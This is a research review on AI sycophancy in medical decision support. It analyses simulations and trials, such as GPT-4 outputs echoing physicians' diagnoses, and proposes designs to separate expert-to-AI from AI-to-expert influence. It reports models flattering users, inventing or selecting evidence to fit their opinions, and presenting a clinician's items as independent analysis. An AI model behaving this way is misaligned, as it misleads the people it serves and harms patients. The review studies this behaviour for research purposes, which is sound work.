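Their user starts out 50% sure of a true statement. In each round she gives an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one. When it is impartial, it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. When it flatters, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just given, inventing it if necessary. The researchers varied the share of flattering replies from 0 to 100% and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral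 if the user became at least 99% confident that the statement was false.

An impartial chatbot almost never caused a spiral, while one that always flattered the user caused spirals in half the conversations. Even 10% flattery reliably raised the rate. A chatbot that invented evidence at random did less harm than one that invented it to please the user, because the random evidence did not follow the user's opinions. Spirals became rarer when the flattering chatbot could report only true evidence, but they still increased with flattery because it could select the evidence that suited the user.

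They then told the user exactly how the chatbot might flatter her, but not how often. She had to work that out from its replies while also learning about the statement. Spirals became much rarer at every rate of flattery, but when 10 to 50% of replies were flattering, they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery was so obvious that she learned to discount it, and spirals became less common.

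Once the user was suspicious, restricting the chatbot to true evidence no longer helped. She was more likely to spiral when it selected true evidence than when it made evidence up, and she spiraled more often the more it flattered her. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selective truths leave fewer statistical traces for her to detect. Flattery from a medical assistant that cites only real findings could therefore be harder to notice than flattery from one that invents them.

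A physician's consultation is much shorter than 100 rounds. In the simulation, each report multiplies or divides a trusting user's odds by 1.5, so moving from 50% to 99% confidence takes 12 more reports on one side than on the other. Three supportive replies would take a physician from 70% to about 89%, which could be enough for her to cancel a scan even though it isn't a delusion.

### Shared evidence without an echo

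An assistant can also repeat what an expert already knows without hearing her opinion. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) give the example of a physician who does not realise that an AI's recommendation already accounts for the key test results, and so counts them twice.

Members of the same group developed this into a model they could fit to data. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, define overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the user already has. Trust is the weight she gives the AI relative to the weight a rational user would give it, so 1 means no discount. A third parameter, awareness, describes how far she allows for the overlap. If she ignores it completely, she adds the two sets of evidence together:

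her final log-odds = her own log-odds + trust × the AI's log-odds

In this model, seeing the AI's advice never makes a rational user less accurate. A user who ignores how much of the AI's evidence she already has can become less accurate if that share exceeds 1 − trust/2 and the AI is weak enough. With full trust, the threshold is one half.

Suppose a physician bases her judgment on 40 equally informative findings and is right 70% of the time. Her assistant uses ten findings, nine of which are among her 40. If she trusts it fully and ignores the overlap, she counts nine findings twice and gains one new one. By the formula, her accuracy falls to about 69.2%. It would have risen to about 70.2% if she had counted each finding once.

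The same example shows how a more capable AI can make the pair less accurate. If nine-tenths of the findings the assistant used were always hers, her accuracy would keep falling as it used more findings, until it reached about 11. After that, the new findings would begin to outweigh the double counting, and her accuracy would return to 70% when the assistant used 32 findings.

These losses are small, never more than about 1.5 percentage points under the formula for a user with full trust. The effect on her confidence is larger. If the assistant had exactly the same 40 findings as she did, counting them twice would never change her answer but would raise 70% confidence to 84%.

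Kong and colleagues fitted their model to ChatBench, a dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The analysis covered 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with AI. The estimated trust was 0.285, so workers gave the AI little more than a quarter of the weight they should have. The overlap was 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama.

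At that level of trust, double counting would do harm only if the overlap were above about 0.86, and these workers were far below that. GPT-4o alone did better than the workers who used it (88.4% against 85.1%), which suggests that trusting it too little hurt their performance more than double counting did. The data also ruled out the possibility that the workers ignored the overlap completely, but could not show how aware of it they were.

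ChatBench may be a poor guide to a physician and her AI assistant, who often read the same chart and so could share much more evidence. The researchers measured the AI's evidence by how often it answered each question correctly over up to 50 runs, so if the AI repeated a worker's answer back to her, the overlap estimate would not include that repetition.

### Experts who shared the AI's mistake

Several experiments have recorded what experts do when an AI happens to share their mistake. Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 11 Swedish physicians to predict which of ten young children would have recurrent ear infections. The physicians first answered alone. They could then change their answers after seeing an algorithm's prediction, and again after seeing an explanation of how it weighed the risk factors. Rosenbacke chose the cases so that the algorithm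 was wrong about four of the children, but told the physicians that it was validated and met national guidelines.

Physicians kept all 24 of their wrong answers when the algorithm was also wrong, and 22 of 31 when it correctly disagreed. One physician said, "I don't change where I'm already correct." Seeing the explanations led physicians to accept more of the algorithm's corrections, but they fixed only one of the 24 shared errors afterward.

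Two experiments on diagnosing skin cancer from images allow the same comparison. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) reanalysed answers from 109 clinicians in their *Reply to* Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy* covers an earlier survey of dermatologists.

| Experiment | Wrong first answers kept when the AI was also wrong | Wrong first answers kept when the AI was right |
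|---|---|---|
| Rosenbacke, ear infections | 24 of 24 (100%) | 22 of 31 (71%) |
| Wies and colleagues, skin cancer | 131 of 150 (87%) | 160 of 359 (45%) |
| Earlier dermatologist survey | 99% | 54% |

Experts clearly kept more of their errors when the AI agreed than when it disagreed. But this whole difference could come from the AI correcting errors when it disagreed, without strengthening them when it agreed. If experts would have kept 95% of their wrong answers without any AI, its agreement made almost no difference. We don't know that percentage because none of these comparisons includes a group that answered a second time without AI. Rosenbacke's physicians also kept all 35 of their correct answers when the algorithm agreed, which isn't evidence of bias.

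The number of shared errors doesn't show influence either. With only two possible answers, a physician and an AI that are both wrong must agree. Rosenbacke's physicians were wrong half the time before seeing the algorithm, so we would expect them to share about 22 of the algorithm's 44 errors by chance, close to the actual 24.

Rosenbacke attributes about two-thirds of final errors to false confirmation. That count includes six answers that physicians first had right but changed after the algorithm's wrong prediction, so they were misled, not confirmed in a mistake. Without those six, the share is 23 of 47, or about half. In the data that Wies and colleagues analysed, it was 131 of 413, or just under a third. The share depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong, and Rosenbacke set that rate at 40%.

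Hiding the AI's suggestions helps estimate how many shared errors are coincidental. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 29 of the 51 consultations where they could see its incorrect suggestion. They also did so in 19 of the 47 where its incorrect suggestion was hidden. The difference (57% against 40%) could be chance. Even if it is real, most of the shared errors would have happened without the physicians seeing the suggestion.

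Rosbach and colleagues compared cases where the AI's estimate of tumour cells was close to a pathology expert's mistaken first estimate with cases where the two were more than 15 percentage points apart. In the close cases, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 in predicting the expert's final estimate, and the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.25. In the distant cases, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. The experts were also more confident in the close cases, at 3.87 on a five-point scale compared with 3.24.

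The researchers interpret this as confirmation bias, but the way they selected cases weakens the evidence. A case counted as close only if the expert's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the expert's final estimate were all wrong in the same direction. This excluded cases in which the expert corrected an error she shared with the AI, such as when both estimates were too high and she then gave the right figure. The distant cases did not have to meet the same condition.

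The difference in confidence may also come from the images, since an expert and an AI are more likely to agree on an image that looks clear. The experts also rated their confidence in the first round, so comparing each expert's two ratings of the same image would show more directly whether the AI's agreement raised her confidence.

### Experts in conversation with an agreeable model

No published trial appears to have measured whether experts who start with a wrong answer keep it after consulting an agreeable language model. The experiments by Manoranjan and colleagues and Geduk and colleagues show how models respond to wrong suggestions, but they don't measure anyone's final decision. The argument that the loop occurs in experts therefore combines evidence that experts can sway models with evidence that experts rarely reconsider when an AI agrees.

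There is a gap between those two findings, because none of the AIs in the ear, skin and pathology experiments saw the expert's first answer. Any agreement was therefore independent and counted as real evidence, just as the independent adviser's did. An expert who gives such agreement extra weight may be reasoning well, but agreement from an AI that is repeating the expert's own view deserves no extra weight. We don't know whether experts would treat the two differently, particularly if they remembered telling the assistant what they thought.

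Experiments in which people talked to a sycophantic model have used lay participants, and the results are inconsistent. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments on personal conflicts, with 1,604 participants in total. Those who got sycophantic replies considered themselves more in the right than those who got non-sycophantic ones. The difference was about half as large when participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds as when they read a single reply about an invented one.

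By contrast, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that advice from a sycophantic model moved people away from their initial leanings on average, in an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision. The model flattered users and offered more considerations in favour of what they already leaned towards, yet their choices became less polarised. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted the opposite. People may have shifted because even a one-sided reply contains some arguments they had not considered, much as the half-echoing adviser still catches 12 of the expert's 30 errors.

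Physicians differ from all these participants in ways that could weaken the loop. The people looking for the number rule could learn only from the sequences the AI showed them, and the simulated user had no other evidence either. A physician can examine the patient's legs or order a blood test, and neither result depends on what she told the assistant. She may also notice that the assistant's list leaves out a disease she expected.

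Other differences could make the effect stronger. A language model can give a physician a fluent new argument for her mistake, built from the patient's real symptoms, whereas a pathologist who sees only a number gets no such argument. A physician who has become too confident may also not order the test that would have corrected her. To find the net effect, researchers would have to compare experts who see output a model produced without knowing their view with experts who see output it produced after reading their mistaken view. A later section describes this design.

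## What trials of who answers first can and cannot show

Whichever of the physician and the AI answers first can't have been influenced by the other's answer, so randomly assigning the order might seem to measure each influence separately. Two recent studies did this, one with a language model that could read the physicians' answers and one with an AI that could not.

### Seventy physicians and a customised GPT-4

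In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US physicians an hour each to work through up to six vignettes. The vignettes and the 19-point scoring scheme came from the trial by Goh and colleagues, in which GPT-4 had barely improved physicians' scores. This time the researchers gave GPT-4 detailed instructions. To broaden the physicians' thinking, they had it offer five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps, although the physicians needed only three of each.

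The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted the case into the AI system, read its analysis and then wrote their answers. The 43 in the AI-second group answered first, using ordinary references such as PubMed or Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its response, and kept or revised what they had written. The model had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers, then show where the two analyses agreed and disagreed and comment on each diagnosis. Physicians in the AI-first group could ask for this comparison too.

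| Who answered | Cases | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| AI-second group, before seeing the AI's analysis | 146 | 75% |
| AI-second group, after seeing it | 146 | 82% |
| AI-first group | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% |

No separate group worked without AI, so the 75% is the score of the AI-second group's own first answers. The AI-second group's gain of about seven points compares the same physicians before and after using AI, and includes whatever they would have gained from a second look at the case without it. The AI-first group's gain of about ten points avoids that problem because it compares two randomly assigned groups. That gain could still be too large if physicians put less effort into a first answer they knew they could revise. But in the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians who had only conventional references scored a median of 74% on the same cases, so these first answers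 were probably not unusually careless.

The AI-first result also fits the earlier suggestion that poor prompts limited how much GPT-4 helped Goh's physicians, because Everett's AI-first physicians only had to paste in the case. But Everett's participants also had more experience with such tools. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in Goh's trial.

After the researchers adjusted for differences between cases and physicians, the AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher than the AI-second group. The 95% interval runs from 1.7 points lower to 7.6 points higher, and it may be too narrow, because they randomised online sessions of up to five physicians, not individuals. They had planned the trial to detect a ten-point difference, which they estimated would take 225 cases. Detecting a three-point difference as reliably would take about 2,500 cases, roughly 11 times as many. The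 trial therefore doesn't show that the two orders work equally well.

The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, with an interval from 1.1 to 16. These items made up four of the 19 points. This was one of several secondary comparisons, and the statistical test apparently treated every case as independent even though each physician contributed three or four cases. Both problems make it easier for a chance difference to look real.

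If the lead is real, it has at least three possible explanations:

- Physicians in the AI-first group moved further towards the AI's suggestions, which were usually good.
- The AI gave worse suggestions in the AI-second group because it had read the physicians' answers.
- Physicians in the AI-second group were reluctant to give up what they had already written.

We can't tell from the scores whether the AI moved the expert, the expert moved the AI, or the expert anchored on herself.

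### The list that should have been independent

While running the sessions, the facilitator noticed that the AI's "independent" analyses seemed to reflect what the physicians had typed. The researchers then randomly sampled 58 cases, 29 from each group, covering two of the six vignettes. They checked how often the AI's output contained everything a physician had proposed.

| What the AI's output contained | AI-first cases | AI-second cases |
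|---|---|---|
| All three of the physician's diagnoses | 3% | 48% |
| All of the physician's next steps | 24% | 52% |

The meaning of the 3% depends on whose answers the researchers used. Physicians in the AI-first group wrote their answers after reading the AI's list, so any overlap between the two could have come from copying. Everett and colleagues avoided this by comparing the AI's lists from both groups with the first answers of AI-second physicians, who had not yet seen any AI output. The 3% is therefore a proper blind rate, and the 45-percentage-point rise measures content steering.

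The AI's list contained all three diagnoses in one case in the AI-first sample and in 14 cases in the AI-second sample. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but two vignettes are too few to show how much the effect varies between patients. Lopez and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed cases from this trial with GPT-4o. The share of runs that had three or more diagnoses in common with the physician rose from 8.3% to 79.4% once the model saw her view.

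Full overlap also limits what the AI can add, because if three of its five diagnoses are already the physician's, at most two can be new to her. In the AI-first sample, all but one of the lists left out at least one of the physician's diagnoses, so those lists had room for three or more that she had not named.

We don't know whether the AI's lists of diagnoses also became less accurate. Everett and colleagues graded the AI's own answers only from the AI-first group, where it had not seen a physician's view. Grading its lists from the AI-second group in the same way would show whether copying the physician had replaced correct diagnoses or only replaced some wrong ones with other wrong ones.

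In a survey after the session, 97% of the AI-second group agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses. So did 96% of the AI-first group, whose AI had not seen their answers. Physicians therefore reported gaining confidence whether or not the AI could have been repeating their views. The survey did not cover individual cases, so it cannot show whether they gained unjustified confidence when the AI repeated their mistakes.

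Everett and colleagues describe two forms of anchoring, but they measured only the AI's anchoring on the physician. They hypothesize that physicians anchor more on the AI when it goes first, and they cite an earlier radiology study as support. The AI-first physicians never gave an answer before seeing the AI's list, so we can't tell which of them it influenced. A researcher could still estimate the list's average influence from the trial's records by counting how often the AI-first physicians' answers matched the list they had read, then subtracting how often the AI-second physicians' first answers matched a list they had not read.

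### Order in a study of skin disease

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also varied the order, but its AI never received the participants' opinions. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The main participants were 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians, and the researchers recruited another 320 medical students for comparison.

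The lay people looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An image-recognition system gave them the right answer for ten photographs and the wrong answer for two. The physicians and students had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin conditions. Their AI was right on about 9.5 of the 12 on average.

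The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of advice. Some saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the image, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V. The image-recognition system made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V wrote reasons for it, even when the diagnosis was wrong.

Among lay people, advice with a written explanation raised accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when the AI was wrong. Advice with only a prediction raised accuracy by 8.6 points and lowered it by 14.6. Written explanations still helped the most overall, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If the effects stayed the same, advice with a written explanation would lower accuracy overall once the AI was wrong more than about 39% of the time (13.4 / (13.4 + 21.1)).

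The physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% of the time with it. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy. Zewe concludes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026) that the clinicians caught the AI's errors. Xu offers an explanation in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), an article from Xu's own department, Columbia DBMI. Experts can check an AI's explanation against what they already know, Xu says, while people with less experience may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

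That may be true, but the physicians had few correct answers to lose. If they were right on 11.5% of the images that the AI got wrong, following it every time would have lowered their accuracy on those images by only 11.5 points. Lay people started at about 70%, so their accuracy could fall much further. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, but her score stays the same. To measure resistance on such a hard task, researchers would need to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

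The comparison with medical students avoids the difference in tasks and suggests that students deferred more. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they gave correct answers only when the AI was right and never when it was wrong. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points higher among students than among physicians.

Someone can meet this definition of deference while ignoring the AI. A physician who ignored it and was right 11.5% of the time would get two such images wrong 78% of the time (0.885²) and could then count as deferential. The measure therefore mixes deference with lack of knowledge, and students generally know less than physicians. This may also partly explain why the deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice.

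To test whether order mattered, the researchers had every participant answer twice. In the person-first groups, participants answered alone, saw the AI's advice and answered again. In the AI-first groups, they saw the advice before their first answer, then answered again with the advice hidden. Final accuracy differed between the orders by half a point among lay people and two points among physicians. Both differences could be due to chance, and the margin of error for physicians was about seven points either way.

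Seeing the AI's advice first seemed to make people more deferential. Among lay people, the deferential share was 8.4 percentage points higher on average with the AI first, though this was not statistically reliable after adjustment. Among physicians who received written explanations, it was 19.0 points higher. Randomisation should have balanced knowledge between the orders, so the flaw in the definition doesn't obviously favour either one. However, the physicians' 19-point rise was the largest of four such differences, and it represents roughly four people, because dividing 153 physicians among eight combinations of order and advice leaves only about 19 in each.

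Xu and colleagues also report that wrong advice did more harm in both populations when it came first. If so, similar final accuracy could hide a real difference between the two orders. With ten correct predictions and two wrong ones, a gain of one point on each correct prediction would cancel an extra loss of five points on each wrong one. If the AI made more mistakes, users would then be more accurate overall when they answered first.

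The researchers' accuracy results don't favour having either the clinician or the AI answer first, and their results on deference are suggestive at best. The researchers nonetheless call these findings clear evidence for having clinicians answer before they see the AI's advice. Everett's trial, if anything, favours letting the AI go first.

### What else changes with the order

A comparison of the two studies shows how many things researchers can change when they change the order.

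| | Everett, AI first | Everett, AI second | Xu, AI first | Xu, person first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the person commit to an answer before seeing the AI's? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does the AI see her answer before giving its own? | No | Yes | No | No |
| How many answers does she give? | One | Two | Two | Two |
| Can she see the AI's advice while giving her final answer? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

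In Everett's trial, the AI-second physicians had committed to their views and shown them to the AI, so we can't separate the effect of committing first from the effect of the AI seeing their views. Xu and colleagues removed the second effect by using an AI that never saw anyone's answer. They also gave everyone two attempts, but only the person-first groups could look at the advice during the last one. People in an AI-first group might have ended with a different answer because they had been anchored, or because they no longer had the advice in front of them.

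Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's list can, by itself, protect a physician from the AI's mistakes or attach her more firmly to her own. If she has correctly written down "pulmonary embolism", she may notice that the list leaves it out and object. But if she has written down "heart failure", she may defend it even when the list correctly puts pulmonary embolism first.

The order can also change how long a physician spends on a case. Everett's AI-second group spent an average of 688 seconds per case, against 631 in the AI-first group. That difference could be chance, but it grew to 92 seconds when the researchers left out six AI-second physicians who had not always followed the instructions, for example by pasting in the case without their answers. Extra time might improve a physician's diagnosis whatever the AI tells her. The groups also used the system differently. In the AI-second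 group, 14 of 43 physicians typed nothing beyond the required material, compared with three of 27 in the AI-first group.

Equal scores can therefore hide two opposite influences. In the earlier example, the physician is right in 70 of 100 cases and the AI in 90, and their errors are unrelated.

Suppose that when the AI goes first, she always adopts its answer. When she goes first, she keeps all seven correct answers that the AI would have missed. But because the AI has read her opinion, it repeats her mistake in seven of the 27 cases where it would have corrected her. She accepts the other 20 corrections.

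| Order | Both right alone (63 cases) | Only the AI right alone (27) | Only the physician right alone (7) | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 63 | 27 | 0 | 90 |
| AI second | 63 | 20 | 7 | 90 |

A trial would find a score of 90% for both orders. The AI misled her in seven cases when it answered first, and she misled it in seven others when she did. If she answered first and the AI worked without seeing her answer, she could get up to 97 right, but only by recognising every correct suggestion and rejecting every wrong one. The next section describes designs that can separate the two influences.

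A difference in scores would be just as hard to interpret. If the AI repeated the physician's mistake in ten of the 27 cases instead of seven, the AI-second score would fall to 87, and the AI-first group would lead by three points, as in Everett's trial. Readers could not tell from this lead how often the AI misled physicians when it went first, which would still be seven times in 100.

### Choosing a workflow

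Order trials can show whether one workflow produces better results overall than another. A hospital choosing between two ways of using the same assistant may not need to know why one works better. It does need a trial large enough to detect a difference that matters to patients, with experts, cases and an AI much like its own.

So far, when the advice was mostly right, participants have done slightly better seeing it early. The AI-first group scored three points higher in Everett's trial, and the family doctors in the trial by Kostopoulou and colleagues also did slightly better with an early list than with a late one. Neither difference was statistically reliable, and neither trial shows which order is better when the advice is often wrong.

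The better order may also change when the hospital replaces its model. In the example above, a model that never repeated the physician's mistakes would raise the AI-second score from 90 to 97 and leave the AI-first score at 90. A model that repeated her mistakes at the same rate as before but was right in only 80 cases would lower the AI-first score to 80, because she adopts all its answers, and the AI-second score to about 88, because she would keep the correct answers that the model missed. The hospital could not have predicted either result from the tie with its old model alone.

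## Study designs that separate the two directions

A trial that varies whether the expert or the AI answers first changes several things at once, so its result can't show how much each influenced the other. A researcher who wants to separate the two directions has to decide which differences to measure, then measure each by changing only one thing.

### The three quantities

An expert records a first answer, v, to a case, x. M(x) is the model's blind output, produced without v, and M(x, v) is its exposed output, produced with v. F(v, m) is the expert's final answer after she has seen an output m.

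| Quantity | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-to-AI influence | M(x, v) − M(x) | Exposed output minus blind output |
| AI-to-expert influence | F(v, m) − F(v, m′) | Final answer after one randomly assigned output, minus final answer after another |
| The loop | F(v, M(x, v)) − F(v, M(x)) | Final answer after the exposed output, minus final answer after the blind output |

Each quantity is an average over many experts, cases and runs. Outputs and answers are words, so the researcher must first turn them into numbers, such as 1 if a list includes a clot and 0 if it doesn't. In the second row, m or m′ can also be no output at all.

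In an invented example, many physicians see the breathless patient and suspect heart failure. The model lists a clot in 80% of blind runs and 45% of exposed runs, so seeing the physicians' view lowers that rate by 35 points. Physicians order the scan 60% of the time if the list they see includes a clot and 20% of the time if it doesn't, a difference of 40 points. The loop is the drop in scans when physicians see exposed outputs instead of blind ones. That drop could be zero or 28 points, even though multiplying the two effects gives 14 points (35% of 40), as the discussion of multiplying effects below explains.

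### Why final agreement cannot recover them

Agreement at the end of a consultation depends on how far each party moved the other and on how often they would have agreed anyway. Economists face the same difficulty when they study schools and neighbourhoods, where people in the same group tend to behave alike. Manski called it the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993), and explained the comparison behind the name in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006). Someone who sees a person and a mirror image move together, but doesn't know how mirrors work, can't tell whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or both respond to something else.

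A little algebra, adapted from Manski's 1991 working paper of the same title, shows how complete the confusion can be. Let z be how strongly the chart points to heart failure. Suppose the physician and the model each reach a judgment, y, by giving a weight of γ to the chart and β to the other's judgment. Then

y = γz + βy, so y = γz / (1 − β)

If both rely entirely on the chart (γ = 1, β = 0), y equals z. If both give half their weight to the chart and half to each other (γ = 0.5, β = 0.5), y also equals z. The final judgments are identical even though only the second pair rely on each other, so a hospital could not tell the two pairs apart however many such records it had.

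The order of messages in a transcript isn't enough to show whether the physician influenced the model or the model influenced her. If she named heart failure first, the model can't have given her the idea in that conversation. But she may have read an AI-written summary of the chart that morning, and the model may have named heart failure because of the swollen ankles rather than because she did. Manski makes the same point about studies that track groups over time, where timing helps only if the researcher knows that influence followed the assumed sequence.

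He concludes that researchers also need experiments and people's own accounts of why they acted. A model's account helps little here, because the models that Lopez and colleagues tested presented the clinician's items as independent analysis.

The number of agreements limits how many could be due to influence, and extra measurements narrow the range. If physicians and an assistant agree in 80 of 100 cases, influence could explain anywhere from none to all of those agreements. If the physicians' first answers show that they changed 12 to match the assistant, then in the other 68 agreements the assistant's output matched what the physician already thought. If the assistant's blind output, produced without seeing the physician's view, also matched in 50 of those 68, exposure to that view accounts for about 18, before allowing for random differences between runs.

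### What rerunning the model makes possible

In most experiments, researchers can't observe the same person both with and without a treatment. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013) explain in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* that finding out how a treatment works is even harder. To measure how much of its effect passes through an intermediate step, researchers would need to observe someone who received the treatment but whose intermediate step was the same as it would have been without it. In one of their examples, a news story about immigration may change readers' opinions by making them anxious. Researchers can't show someone the story and also hold her anxiety at exactly the level she would have felt without it.

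The researcher can do the equivalent with an AI assistant. The treatment is including the physician's view in the model's input, and the intermediate step is the model's output. Because that output is text, the researcher can rerun the model from the same point without the view the physician has stated, and show her the result.

A physician cannot judge the same case twice as if for the first time, and a two-week delay only approximates this. Each physician can therefore give a final answer under only one condition per case, so the researcher must compare randomly assigned groups.

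The rerun has to match the original in everything except the expert's view, including the model version and settings. Any memory of earlier chats should be off. Companies update their models, so it is safest to produce both outputs at the same time.

### The designs compared

The table lists seven designs in rough order of how much they identify. A design identifies a quantity if unlimited data from it would reveal the quantity's value.

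| Design | Held fixed | Varied | Identifies | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement counts | Nothing | Nothing | How often the two agree | All three quantities |
| Randomised order | Cases and model | Who answers first | Which workflow scores better | Why it scores better |
| Planted errors | Case | Whether the advice is right | AI-to-expert influence | Expert-to-AI influence and the loop |
| Paired runs | Case, model and instructions | Whether the model sees the expert's view | Expert-to-AI influence | What the expert does next |
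| Three-group trial | Case and the request for a first answer | No output, blind output or exposed output | All three quantities | The effect of agreement by itself |
| Random agreement | Case and style of output | Whether the output agrees with the expert | The effect of agreement | How often a real model agrees |
| Turn-by-turn randomisation | The conversation so far | Whether the next reply draws on her view | The loop at each turn | The effect of any one whole conversation |

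When a trial varies whether the expert or the AI goes first, the groups can also differ in small features of the workflow. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's comparison of the two analyses was optional only for physicians in the AI-first group, which could explain some of the difference between the groups' results.

Researchers can use a real model's mistakes instead of planting errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians who assess skin conditions each completed 16 rounds with a model. The invitation did not disclose that the model's answers or citations were wrong on some questions. But researchers can't use fixed advice, whether its errors are planted or real, to study what happens when a model's answer shifts towards the physician's view.

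A paired run measures that bending, usually by comparison with a blind output. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by Conlon and Schwardmann, includes a version without one. They wrote two opening messages for each of 30 decisions, one for a user leaning each way, and sent all 60 to their own chatbot and 102 other models. Their chatbot's first reply was 23 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when it favoured the user's leaning. The two messages have the same form, so the difference can't arise because only one contains an opinion. Without a neutral message, though, the researcher can't tell whether the model moved equally towards both leanings or only towards one.

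Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that their paired runs did not measure how the model's behaviour feeds back into human decisions. A trial with three groups can measure this.

### The three-group trial

Every expert first reads the case and records her diagnosis, her confidence and what she would do next. She can't edit these answers later. The researcher then runs the model on the case alone to get the blind output, and on the case with her answers attached to get the exposed output. A computer randomly assigns her to see no output, the blind output or the exposed output. She then answers the same questions again.

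Experts who see no output should get the same time to reconsider. Graders should not know which group an answer came from or whether it was a first or final answer. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) offers a model for this blind grading. Participants drafted emails unaided, then revised them after feedback from AIs with different levels of sycophancy. The grader scored each draft without knowing which AI the writer had used or which draft came first.

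The researcher can now estimate all three quantities:

- The pairs of outputs give the expert's influence on the AI. The researcher has these for every expert, including those who saw nothing.
- Final answers in the blind-output group, minus those in the no-output group, give the influence of an AI that has not heard the expert's view.
- Final answers in the exposed-output group, minus those in the blind-output group, give the loop.

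The difference between the exposed-output and no-output groups is also worth reporting because it measures the assistant's overall effect on physicians who type in what they suspect.

The loop could be harmful even if it averaged zero. An assistant that repeats the physician's view may protect her correct answers from its own mistakes but also leave her mistakes uncorrected, and the two effects could cancel out. The researcher should therefore report the loop separately for experts whose first answers were right and those whose first answers were wrong. This comparison is fair because the experts gave those answers before the computer assigned them to groups.

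It would be unfair to compare experts whose assistant happened to agree with those whose assistant happened to disagree. Agreement is more common on easy cases and with better physicians, so the two groups would differ in more than what they read.

But the researcher can single out the cases in which the blind and exposed outputs differ in substance, since both outputs exist before the computer chooses between them. If the two lists contain the same diagnoses in the same order, it hardly matters which one the physician sees. If the lists differ in 30% of cases and the loop averages 6 points across all cases, it averages about 20 points in the cases that differ, which is easier to detect. Most trials don't allow this, because the researcher observes only one of the two intermediate steps for each participant.

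#### Keeping experts unaware

Experts should not know whether the AI output they see drew on their notes. If they did, their final answers would reflect both the change in the text and their reaction to knowing that the model had read their view. Imai and colleagues prove that randomizing only the treatment can't separate two such paths. For yes-or-no measures, the range of possible values for the effect through the intermediate step always includes zero. They describe a brain stimulation study in which every participant wore the same apparatus and nobody knew whether it was active. The equivalent here is to tell every expert, truthfully, that she may see an AI analysis, which may or may not have drawn on her notes.

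This makes the trial less like ordinary practice, where a physician who types her suspicion into an assistant knows she has done so and might discount its agreement. To test whether experts do this, the researcher can add two more groups and tell them truthfully whether the model was given their answer before it produced its output. If experts give the model's agreement as much weight when it was given their answer as when it wasn't, they are showing correlation neglect.

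Kong and colleagues used a similar contrast when they paired the same workers with two AIs that shared different amounts of the workers' evidence. The weight a worker gives the AI should change with the overlap if the worker is rational, but not if the worker neglects the overlap. Both overlaps were small, and comparing blind and exposed outputs would probably give a stronger contrast, at least with a model that copies a lot.

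### The nearest existing studies

No published study appears to have used the three-group design, with either experts or lay people. Conlon and Schwardmann came closest. Their 1,510 participants each faced ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much of a sum to share with a stranger. For each decision, participants first pressed a button to show which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to no chat, an ordinary chatbot, or a chatbot instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Participants did not know about that instruction.

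But the suggested opening message told both the ordinary chatbot and the more sycophantic one which way the participant was leaning, so no group saw output produced without that information. The experiment compares these two chatbots with no chat. Many of the decisions had no correct answer, so the researchers measured how far apart people with opposite leanings ended up. The ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. The gap with the more sycophantic chatbot was not reliably different from the gap with no chat.

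The loop could still have been large in that experiment. A chatbot with no information about the participants' leanings might have narrowed the gap by much more than 0.22. If so, the ordinary chatbot's sycophancy preserved part of the gap, even though talking to it narrowed the gap overall. The difference between the two chatbots suggests an effect in this direction, but measuring its size would require a group that saw outputs generated without that information.

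Everett and colleagues also had most of the elements the design needs. Their AI-second physicians recorded first answers and saw exposed outputs, while their AI-first physicians saw blind outputs without recording anything. With a group that recorded first answers and then saw blind outputs, they could have measured the loop. To complete the design, they would also have needed a group that reconsidered without seeing any output.

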